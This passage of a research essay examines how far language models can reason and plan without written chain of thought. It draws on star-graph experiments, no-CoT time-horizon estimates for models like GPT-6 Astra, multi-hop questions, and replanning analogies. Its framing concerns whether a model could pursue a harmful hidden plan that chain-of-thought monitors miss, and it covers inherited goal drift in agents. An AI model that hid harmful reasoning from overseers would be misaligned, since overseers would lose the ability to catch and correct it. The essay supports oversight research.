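The Alder-to-Maple map doesn't meet this requirement. Cedar is the only neighbour of Alder with two onward roads, so a model could pick it for that reason alone. Models do use such cues. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that when models answered directly, their accuracy depended strongly on how many links led into each candidate answer.

A *star graph* removes these cues. Several chains of towns, all equally long, lead out from one centre:

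- Alder, Cedar, Hazel, Maple
- Alder, Birch, Fern, Oak
- Alder, Elm, Gorse, Rowan

The model receives the roads in random order and must name the town next to Alder on the way to Maple. Cedar, Birch and Elm now look alike, because each has one road from Alder and one onward road. The experimenters rename the towns at random for every map. A model that guesses among Alder's neighbours is right a third of the time. To do better, it has to connect Maple with Alder through the whole chain of roads between them.

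In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star graphs to test how many steps models can learn to carry out before they output anything. They count one step for each town in a chain beyond the centre, so the map above has three. They trained each model on maps of a single length, with the right answer as the only training signal. When a model succeeded, they retrained its original version on chains one town longer. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they switched off its written reasoning and put three solved maps in its prompt.

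| Model | Maps it learned from | Longest chains on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | 3, in the prompt | 7 steps |

Model size helped more with the number of chains than with their length. The small transformer failed on three-step maps with ten chains, which all the fine-tuned models solved. But a model thousands of times larger could only handle chains one or two steps longer.

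### Beating chance and being reliable

The last column shows what Xu and colleagues call *latent planning capacity*, and the standard for it is low. They tested maps with two, three, four, five and ten chains. A model has the capacity for a given length if, for at least one of these numbers of chains, random guessing would match its score less than once in 100,000 tries. Meeting that standard takes 26 right answers on 100 maps with ten chains, or about 55% right on 2,048 maps with two chains.

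For the fine-tuned models this matters little, because they either solved nearly every map of a given kind or did no better than guessing. On five-step maps, though, GPT-4o succeeded with two, three, five and ten chains but failed with four. Four chains can't be harder than both three and five, so whether the model learned the method probably depended on luck in the training run.

GPT-5.4 declined more gradually. The table shows its results averaged over the five chain counts and corrected for guessing, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The last column shows the results we would expect from a constant error rate per step, set to match the result at six steps.

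| Steps | No examples | Three examples | Constant error rate of 7.5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 99% | 79% |
| 4 | 86% | 99% | 73% |
| 5 | 46% | 82% | 68% |
| 6 | 19% | 63% | 63% |

When given examples, GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes up to four steps and then got worse quickly. A constant error rate per step wouldn't produce this pattern. It looks more like the model runs out of layers, or of steps it has learned, on more and more of the maps as the number of steps grows. But the accuracy figures alone can't rule out an error rate that rises from one step to the next.

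### Finding a method and carrying it out

Models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step maps never beat guessing, but the best models trained on maps of at most five steps beat guessing on maps of up to eight. The same network could therefore carry out longer chains than it could learn by training on them directly. Xu and colleagues distinguish *discovering* a method from *executing* it, and in these runs discovery failed at shorter lengths than execution did.

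Other results point to a learning limit. The small transformer had eight layers, and versions with 16 and 32 layers still failed at four steps, so a lack of layers wasn't the cause. When the large models learned to write the towns one by one from the goal backward, they solved 20-step maps after about 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues then trained the small transformer to write the whole trace and removed the written towns one at a time, so it had to work out the missing ones internally. It reached six steps this way instead of three, but only on maps with two chains.

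A model that has found the method can still fail by not tracing the correct chain all the way back. Xu and colleagues examined the wrong answers that fine-tuned models gave on maps longer than those used in training. In many, the model named a town on the correct chain but too far from the centre, the equivalent of answering "Hazel" instead of "Cedar". Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

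This is evidence against the usual kind of accumulating error. If a look-up had returned Fern instead of Hazel, the trace would have continued to Birch, on the wrong chain. But skipping a look-up would leave the trace on the right chain, so the analysis doesn't rule out that kind of error.

A depth limit would produce unfinished traces because the model would run out of layers before finishing the chain. A learning limit would also produce them if the model had learned to do a fixed number of look-ups and then stop. The learning limit seems more likely for Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained only on three-step maps and did no better than guessing on four-step ones. Unfinished traces made up a smaller share of the more capable models' errors, and the causes of their other errors are unclear. Training the same networks on chains of mixed length would help separate the two explanations, because if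 they then managed longer chains, a lack of layers did not cause their earlier failures.

### Why a right answer alone teaches so little

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* why training on the final answer works so badly for long chains. Suppose a network could perform any of ten operations at each step in the chain, and only one of them is the correct look-up. A single wrong operation leads to an arbitrary place, and the answer is no better than a guess. A chain with four correct operations out of five therefore scores no better than a chain with none. Training normally improves a network through small changes that each raise the score a little, but here the score doesn't rise until the whole chain is right.

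Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. But if easier problems also reward every shorter chain, training can learn one operation at a time.

| Steps | Combinations to search if only the full chain scores | Operations to try if each shorter chain scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 8 | 100 million | 80 |
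| 20 | $10^{20}$ | 200 |

Real training doesn't pick operations from a list, so only the contrast between the columns matters. But the small transformer behaved much as this account predicts. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought it to chance level. It then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or memorised its training maps and got no better on new ones.

An ordinary transformer also has to learn the same look-up again for each step in the chain. A looped transformer can learn it once and reuse it, so it might discover long chains more easily.

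### The shortcut that hides the problem

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model on 200,000 star graphs per experiment, and none of them did better than guessing.

Their models had to write the whole route from the centre outward. During training, a model sees the correct towns up to the one it has to predict. Once "Cedar" is in the text, the model can find "Hazel" with a single forward look-up, without using the goal. Only the first town requires tracing back from Maple, so most of the training signal goes into learning the easy look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. When they put a random neighbour of the centre into the route, the models almost always followed that chain to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models that wrote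 the route backward from the goal learned the task far better.

Xu and colleagues asked only for the first town, so their models couldn't use this shortcut. But the shortcut is only part of the explanation, because Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several ways to make the task learnable without removing it. He argues that models need training problems that contain smaller versions of the same task.

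The reported failure also conflicts less with *The Depth Ceiling* than it seems to. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed on chains of four towns. Frydenlund's small transformers also failed at four under standard training, even with maps of only nine towns and 100 million fresh examples. Xu and colleagues' small transformer succeeded only at three and failed at four, and they point out that Bachmann and Nagarajan had not looked at such short chains.

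### Starting with short routes

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much further with a transformer of only six layers. They trained it on 883 million maps, with equal numbers requiring each lookahead from one to 20 steps. The maps were more varied than star graphs, but they were designed so that crude rules wouldn't solve them. The network became nearly perfect, and Xu and colleagues say such training produced lookahead of at least 15 steps in a single pass.

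| | Bachmann and Nagarajan | Xu and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the whole route | the first town | the next town |
| Route lengths in training | one | one | mixed, up to 20 steps |
| Maps for a small model | 200,000 | 100,000 | 883 million |
| Result for a small model | no better than guessing | 3 steps | at least 15 steps |

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of lengths, which works as a *curriculum*. A network learns to solve the short maps and then extends the same method one step at a time. But the amount of data also differed enormously, and the two effects can't be separated from the table alone. Frydenlund's experiments help separate them because all his models trained on the same large number of fresh maps. Standard training on maps of one length failed, and mixing the lengths was one of several changes that made the task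 learnable. His models also learned small maps when he moved the goal to a random town along the chain, which creates shorter routes within the same map.

The six-layer network looked 20 steps ahead by using the doubling method described earlier, merging sets of reachable towns in each layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which $k$ layers can look

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

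steps ahead, and proves that training on carefully chosen written solutions can find it. With eight layers, that makes 33 steps, compared with the three that an eight-layer network found from answers alone.

Training methods other than a curriculum can also help. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that small networks learned to trace star graphs backward when they had to predict two tokens at a time. The forward shortcut is less useful in that setup because the second token depends on a town that the model hasn't been given yet. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a training signal for every step. The models reached 15 to 18 steps on star graphs, and up to 31 in longer runs. Xu and colleagues' way of counting would add one step to each of these figures. The five-step ceiling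 for fine-tuned models therefore reflects how they were trained, and ordinary transformers can handle much longer chains.

Better training also has limits. When Saparov and colleagues trained a network on maps of up to 12 steps, it could handle maps of 13 and 14 steps but none longer. Its layers could have merged larger sets, but it had learned to merge only as much as its training maps required. With the network fixed at eight layers, the share of successful training runs fell almost to zero as the maps grew, and making the networks bigger didn't help. Letting the networks write out their search reduced the number of layers they needed but didn't solve the problem.

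Frydenlund's methods also stopped working as he added chains or lengthened them. He suspects the hard part is following a series of links, since some of his networks correctly named the first town of a chain but couldn't find the last. If this carries over to language models, a hidden plan that draws on many scattered facts would be harder to learn than one with the same number of steps on a small map.

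### What ordinary training offers

Commercial models train on text that contains inferences of varying length. Written solutions often leave out a step, so a model that predicts the next word sometimes has to take two steps at once. This resembles a curriculum, although nobody designed it as one. GPT-5.4 did better than chance on five-step star graphs without examples or special training, and five steps was also the most that GPT-4o managed with fine-tuning. GPT-5.4's broad training had apparently taught it a method that it could apply to an unfamiliar puzzle.

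But this natural curriculum probably contains few long chains, since writers usually write out the steps of a difficult argument. Saparov and colleagues tested a comparable situation by training a network on ordinary random maps. Most of these maps needed only one or two steps, and maps became exponentially rarer as the number of steps grew. The network's accuracy was low even on five-step maps, which were included in its training.

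Companies could change the mixture without meaning to. If they reward a model for short answers, it benefits from leaving out any written step it can do internally. As it gets better at doing steps internally, it can leave out more. The small transformer went from three steps to six when Xu and colleagues gradually removed its written steps. These experiments don't address whether rewarding brevity has the same effect in large models.

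A model may also be able to plan further ahead than it normally does. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the activations of Qwen-3 models towards a chosen later word in prose, the models showed some planning, and larger models showed more.

There seem to be no public star-graph results for commercial models released after GPT-5.4, though GPT-6 Astra has completed ten-step look-ups of another kind without an error. A low score on star graphs would not show how long a newer model's hidden plans can be, because the model may never have learned to trace such graphs. To find its limit, testers would also have to fine-tune it on short and long chains together and see how far it gets.

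## Whether larger and newer models reason longer without writing

According to premise 5, neither larger models nor better training will make hidden plans much longer. If so, each new generation of models should fail at about the same level of difficulty when it has to answer without writing anything first. Most measurements contradict this, although they show less about the number of steps in a plan than the headline figures suggest.

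### Timing a model that may not write

A *no-CoT time horizon* is METR's 50% time horizon, measured in human working time, for models that write no reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated it from easy mathematics problems. Greenblatt had no human times for these problems, so he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the median participant in the AIME, an American school competition, would need for each one.

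Six months later, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and a large team, extended this to 43 benchmarks (sets of test questions) and 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The suite, Think Fast, includes mathematics, programming, general knowledge and puzzles. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in text. The main results come from questions with very short answers, because a model can reason within a long answer, for instance in a program's comments. The researchers measured how long people took on some questions and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the time for many of the others.

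They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the success rate on tasks that take people a time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T)^b}$$

where a larger $b$ means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer.

The team's second measure doesn't involve people. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing, and recorded the fewest tokens it needed in any attempt.

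| | Human time | Tokens that o3-mini needs |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 373 days (167 to 691) | 437 days (341 to 571) |
| Forecast for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Forecast for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

Horizons with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as horizons without it. The two trends were similar until GPT-4. Ward and colleagues say the trends then split because most later gains came from reasoning in text.

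The trend is less certain than a single doubling time suggests. When the team used only questions with measured human times, the doubling time hardly changed, at 349 days, but the interval widened to 166–1,883 days. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, partly because very few of the short-answer questions take people more than half an hour.

### Astra and the ten invented tests

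OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, about five months after the last model in the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by members of the Think Fast team, used 37 of the team's benchmarks to put the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At the old rate, the horizon would have taken almost two and a half years to grow from 3 minutes to 15, and 17 months to reach even 8.

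Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A fit to the real scores alone gave 2.5 hours, with no upper limit. The researchers considered this implausible, so they added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

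The result depends heavily on how many such benchmarks they invent. The next table gives medians over resampled versions of the data, so its values differ somewhat from the single best fits above. The shortest invented tasks take two hours in each case.

| Invented benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to unlimited |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
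| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

A commenter objected that the upper end of the estimate restates the assumption. Nobody had tested Astra on many tasks of two to four hours, and the commenter would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate there. One of the researchers replied that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes, so there are surely harder versions on which it would score zero. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many of those puzzles belong in a fair sample. The lower end, around 8 minutes, is much better supported than the upper end.

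The 80% horizon changes little when the invented tests are left out, from about 1.5 minutes to about 1 minute, so Astra is reliable without writing only on very short tasks. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a 50% horizon of 19 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 6 minutes, four times the fitted value. Astra should succeed on 34% of one-hour tasks according to the fitted curve, compared with 11% under constant risk.

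The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. In December, the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported newer AISI figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests got beyond about 6 minutes. The figures accompany AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes how several properties that overseers rely on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

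Since the intervals for GPT-5.5 and Astra overlap, the scores on individual tests are better evidence of a jump than the horizons:

| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (patterns in coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
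| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |
| Spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions | 56% | 54% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Unlike GPT-5.5, it was told to answer in "immediate-recall mode", which may have helped somewhat but seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

### Why minutes are not steps

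Human working time is a poor measure of how many dependent steps a task requires. Taken alone, the sabotage test in the last row of the table would give Astra a horizon of one and a half to two and a half hours, the longest of any benchmark for which the researchers could calculate one. At the other extreme, Astra's horizon on KenKen is about 15 seconds. People need hours for the sabotage test because they have to read all of a long record. A transformer processes the record's tokens in parallel, so human reading time is weak evidence of how many steps the judgment takes.

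Tests with pairs of facts separate parallel from serial work more cleanly. A model can look up both facts at the same time when asked for the age at which Euler died plus the atomic number of uranium. A two-hop question, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, requires the first fact before the model can look up the second. A person who knows the facts takes about as long to answer either question. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% of the sums right, with each question repeated five times in the prompt. On two-hop questions it did worse than the older Claude Opus 4, which got 31% right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of the sums right, but only 36% of similar ones when it also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum.

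The time a person takes on a problem also overstates how much reasoning a model needs when the model can rely on recall. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual knowledge, so a model may already know what a person would have to work out. In competition mathematics, people also spend much of their time on approaches that fail. A model that recognises the type of problem can skip that search, so a problem that takes a person 40 minutes may need only a short chain of reasoning.

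*Filler tokens* also indicate how much of the work is parallel. These are tokens with no useful content, such as a count from 1 to 500 placed after the question. In an ordinary transformer they add positions for computation but no layers, so they allow more parallel work without lengthening the longest possible chain of sequential steps. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to almost 90%, and its score on graduate-level science questions by about 4 percentage points. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, even counting to 10 lowered Astra's score by 14 points. So part of Astra's mathematical ability depends on how much it can compute in parallel, which has little to do with the length of a plan.

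The second measure has a similar weakness, because a written solution of 1,500 tokens includes restatements, checks and false starts that a network doesn't have to reproduce when it finds the answer internally.

### Counting hops

Questions that chain facts together come closer to measuring dependent steps. Before Astra, the best results on a set of such questions came from Gemini 3 Pro:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
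|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler tokens | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

The questions had many possible answers, so guessing the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. On four-hop questions, every model did about as badly as this guessing strategy.

Rohan Subramani doubted Astra's 30-minute horizon and suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the published test problems, so he tested it on 24 questions and puzzles of his own. He gave each one at least 20 times to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. One family of questions describes a capital whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each version describes the capital less directly than the one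 before.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani places Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly obscure, and Sol's at two to three. He no longer suspects that contamination is the main explanation, because OpenAI could not have trained Astra on questions he had just invented. But he also notes that the questions Astra fails would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes. A model can therefore have a horizon of half an hour and still fail a two-minute question whose steps all depend on one another.

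Astra does much better when the chain is more uniform, and it made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links in the suite's look-up task. Some of the difference is probably due to where the facts come from. Claude Opus 4.5, which was weak at chaining facts from memory, made no mistakes on two and three hops when the experimenter put a table for each hop in the prompt and repeated the material, and it was right more than 75% of the time on four hops. The difficulty seems to come more from recalling one fact after another than from following a chain.

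### Long calculations and their shortcuts

*LatentMathBench* uses much longer chains. Its problems are randomly generated programs with a few variables, where each line changes one variable, such as "b = b - d" followed by "d = a + 1". The model must give the final value of one variable straight away. Astra's 50% horizon, counted in lines, was about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The comparison covers only OpenAI models because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

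These programs have more steps than Astra can manage in Subramani's questions, and the order of the text may be part of the reason. The first operation in a program comes first in the text, so the network can start calculating while it is still reading, whereas the starting point in the airport question comes at the end.

Some of Astra's success came from shortcuts. In long programs with a single variable, it could predict the final result from statistical regularities without carrying out every step. The CODI networks of Liang and Pan had learned a similar shortcut.

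Two later versions of the benchmark block the most obvious shortcuts. One only swaps values between variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, a bitwise comparison. Unlike multiplication and division, these operations can produce any value, so an early number keeps affecting the result. All the models scored lower, but Astra still lasted about three times as long as the others. Shortcuts had inflated the absolute scores much more than they inflated Astra's lead.

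This lead is hard to explain by depth alone. OpenAI puts the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Astra lasted seven times as long as GPT-4 on the original version of the test.

### Does accuracy fall as compounding errors would predict?

Horizons pooled across very different kinds of tasks can't show whether larger and newer models reason longer without writing. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, did well on tasks of less than a minute and on tasks of about an hour, but poorly on five-minute ones. A fixed error rate per minute can't produce this pattern. It arises because almost all of the longest tasks came from the sabotage test.

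Chains of look-ups are more informative. If the suite's thousand look-up questions are spread evenly over lengths of one to ten, Astra made 5,500 look-ups in a row without an error. If its error rate were above 0.055% per look-up, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a mistake. Even at that rate, half of all chains would run for more than 1,200 look-ups without an error. The rate may not stay so low in longer chains, and Astra may have combined several look-ups into one operation. But accumulating errors clearly don't limit it at ten steps on this task.

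GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the same questions. A constant error rate of 8.6% per look-up would produce that score, but a network that never errs on chains of up to six look-ups and always fails on longer ones would score nearly the same, 60%. Only the scores for each chain length could distinguish these two explanations.

Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens, correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions about facts recalled from memory. If each further hop preserved 60% of the right answers, it would get 36% with three hops and 22% with four. It got 34% with three hops but almost none with four.

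Subramani's questions don't show a constant loss of accuracy per hop either. Replacing "the Danube" with "the river through Ulm" made almost no difference to Astra's accuracy, and the gap between 70% and 62% could be chance with 50 runs each. Then replacing "Ulm" with "Einstein's birthplace" cut the number of right answers by two thirds, although his birthplace is among the best-known facts about him. This looks more like a limit on how many hops Astra can do without writing than like occasional mistakes. But the questions all belong to one family, and the repeated runs only measure how much Astra's answers to them vary, so they don't show how it would do on other questions with the same number of hops.

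One explanation for a steep fall is the order in which a network stores its facts. As in the experiment by Biran and others, a model may find one fact too high in the stack to use it for the next. If each fact sits in one layer at random, two facts are in the right order half the time, three facts one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. A looped model gets another chance each time it runs through its layers:

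| Hops | One pass through the layers | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 23% | 78% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 8% | 50% |

The first column is very close to Gemini 3 Pro's 46% and 18% without filler tokens. The match may be a coincidence, since Claude Opus 4 did much worse. The model behind the table is also too simple, because networks probably store many facts in several layers, and filler tokens raised Gemini's scores above the first column without adding any layers. Still, the table shows how a second pass, which only doubles the depth, could raise the chance of answering a four-hop question from almost zero to about half. Subramani suggests that looping helped Astra in this way, though OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra loops.

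A model with perfectly accurate activations would still fail because of misplaced facts, so these failures don't come from accumulating noise. They are closest to a depth limit, although they also depend on training, which determines where the facts are stored.

### How much of the progress comes from scale

Premise 5 is wrong about newer models. The horizon without writing doubled roughly every year before Astra, which in 2026 passed the forecast for 2028. The hop tests matter more here, because human minutes are a loose measure of that horizon. GPT-4 almost always failed at two hops, while Astra often succeeded at four. Astra also had a lead of similar size on LatentMathBench after its creator had blocked the shortcuts. Progress has not been uniform, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

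The effect of size is hard to isolate in commercial models, because their size, data, training and sometimes architecture all change at once. Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower *perplexity*, meaning that it predicts the next token better. Companies lower perplexity whenever they improve pretraining, whether through size or better data. If this relationship holds, reasoning without writing will keep improving even if nobody tries to improve it. The researchers expect that scaling will make models harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

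Subramani is not convinced that general intelligence explains why Astra can retrieve more facts in sequence. He argues that a more intelligent model could equally well have done the additional reasoning in text, so some specific mechanism must be responsible. His argument is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because better pretraining might work partly by storing facts in more layers.

Size alone has had a modest effect in experiments that isolate it somewhat better. In the star-graph experiments of Xu and colleagues, models thousands of times larger gained only one or two steps. One could therefore narrow premise 5 to the claim that making a network bigger adds few dependent steps if its design and training stay the same. This may well be true, but it gives overseers little protection, because companies change the design and training with nearly every model they release.

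## Whether a long plan must be held in one computation

According to premise 1, a harmful plan that overseers miss must run through many dependent steps in the model's activations. Chess gives a reason to doubt this. A player who can look only five moves ahead can still win a sixty-move game, because the board stores the result of every earlier move and she looks ahead again from the current position before each new one. If she misjudged something three moves ago, the consequences are on the board and she can try to repair them.

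Errors affect these two ways of playing very differently. Suppose the player gets each imagined move wrong with a fixed probability, and one wrong move spoils the rest of that line. A sixty-move plan made once, at the start, works only if all sixty moves are right. If she plans again before every move, a faulty plan ruins the game only when it leads her to play a move she can't recover from. The last column assumes that one in 50 faulty plans does this.

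| Errors per imagined move | A sixty-move plan has no errors | A five-move look has no errors | Replanning survives sixty moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 95% | 94% |
| 5% | 5% | 77% | 76% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 59% | 61% |

The advantage depends on that assumption. If every wrong look were fatal, a player who replans with a 1% error rate would survive only 5% of the time, because the player imagines 300 moves in total instead of 60. At that error rate, replanning is better as long as fewer than about one in five wrong looks are fatal.

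Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, contains a network that works this way, proposing a move after a single pass through 15 layers. Researchers have studied a version that receives only the current position, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next. It performs as well as the original, which also receives earlier positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information out of activations. It predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were weak at that distance. The full engine adds a search to this network, so it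 can look beyond the seventh move.

Some tasks need even less look-ahead. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examines 155 simulated environments, including 67 Atari games. For each action, the researchers calculated how much reward an agent would collect on average if it took that action and then acted at random. In many of the environments, an agent that always picks the action with the highest average plays optimally. This can work only where random play sometimes earns a reward, because otherwise every action has the same average.

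### The text as a chessboard

A language model is in a similar position to the chess player. At every token, it has access to the whole text so far, including its own earlier words. If it works as an agent, the text also contains the results of its actions. It can use a half-finished program to work out what remains to be written, or an error message to work out what went wrong.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize this kind of memory mathematically in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees some other observation came before it. For example, a folded page corner shows a reader that she has opened the book before. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

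Martin and colleagues also trained simple agents to find a hidden goal on a 13 by 13 grid, where each agent could see only the nine nearest cells. When the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than an agent with 64 and no path. The agent hadn't made that path, so it was more a guide than a memory. But they also found evidence of the effect when the agent left a trail as it searched, even though it hadn't been trained to record information this way. Some kinds of path didn't help.

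Rereading its own earlier answers can also lead a model to make more mistakes, as happened when Sinha and colleagues planted errors in those answers. Looking at the board again doesn't have this effect on a careful chess player, so a model may benefit less from each new look than she does.

### Keeping the same goal

An agent that replans must keep its goal but doesn't have to remember its plan. A goal that training put in the weights is available in every forward pass, whereas the agent can lose track of a goal that exists only in the text as more text accumulates, and overseers can read it.

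*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested how well agents keep a stated goal in a simulation where they traded stocks for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly stuck to maximising profit, even under pressure to do something else. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and did not return to it.

Drift does not always grow without limit. In the conversations studied in *Drift No More?* (2025), models at first moved away from the user's original instructions, but the drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. The researchers model this with a recurrence that settles at a stable level, much as noise in a latent state does when each step shrinks the old error.

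There could still be a limit on how consistently models pursue a harmful goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides models' errors into bias, which pushes every attempt in the same direction, and variance, which differs from attempt to attempt. Harmful choices that vary at random would be like industrial accidents and wouldn't add up to a plan. As models become more capable, the share of errors due to variance rises or falls depending on how hard the task is. Larger reasoning budgets reduce the share. Such a limit would come from inconsistency in a model's aims and have little to do with errors accumulating in its activations.

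### When a plan has to be complete in advance

Replanning doesn't help with every task. On the star graph, where several chains of one-way roads lead out of Alder, a driver has to trace the chain to Maple before she leaves. She wouldn't have to if the roads ran both ways, because she could try each chain in turn, or if a signpost in Alder named the last town on each chain.

How far she has to look ahead therefore depends on the distance between a choice she can't undo and the first sign of whether it was right. She may have to plan all of a short journey before setting out, yet never need to look more than three roads ahead on a journey of a thousand.

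Feedback can also be missing altogether, as when someone writes instructions that another person will carry out later without being able to ask questions. Coordinating without messages is similarly difficult because each party has to work out what the other will do. Thomas Schelling observed that people often solve this problem by picking the option that stands out, which game theorists call a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A focal point can replace a long chain of reasoning about a single choice, but a long series of coordinated moves would need an obvious option at every stage.

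Oversight makes more moves irreversible, because an overseer who notices one harmful action can stop all the later ones. A model with a harmful goal therefore has fewer chances to repair a mistake than a chess player does. If each action had a 1% chance of revealing the goal, independently of the others, overseers would catch 45% of such attempts within 60 actions. This is the same compounding formula applied to visible actions, so oversight would protect people even if the model's activations were free of errors. That protection depends on how well overseers understand what they see, just as a chess player can see all of her opponent's moves and still lose.

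### How far ahead models plan while writing

If models can replan at every token, they may have little reason to plan far ahead, and most measurements suggest that they don't. In the couplets that Hanna and Ameisen studied, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, mostly without preparing for it. Near the end of the second line, features that represent the approaching line end became active, and attention then retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line, which was still in the context.

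Hanna and Ameisen also changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models had chosen them to lead to that ending.

*What's the plan?* reaches a more positive conclusion about 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers steered one model towards words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, they took second lines that models had written, removed the last word and the first line, and asked the models to complete them. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance in every case. This result is compatible with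 Hanna and Ameisen's if the preparation is real but weak, because their test was harder than beating chance.

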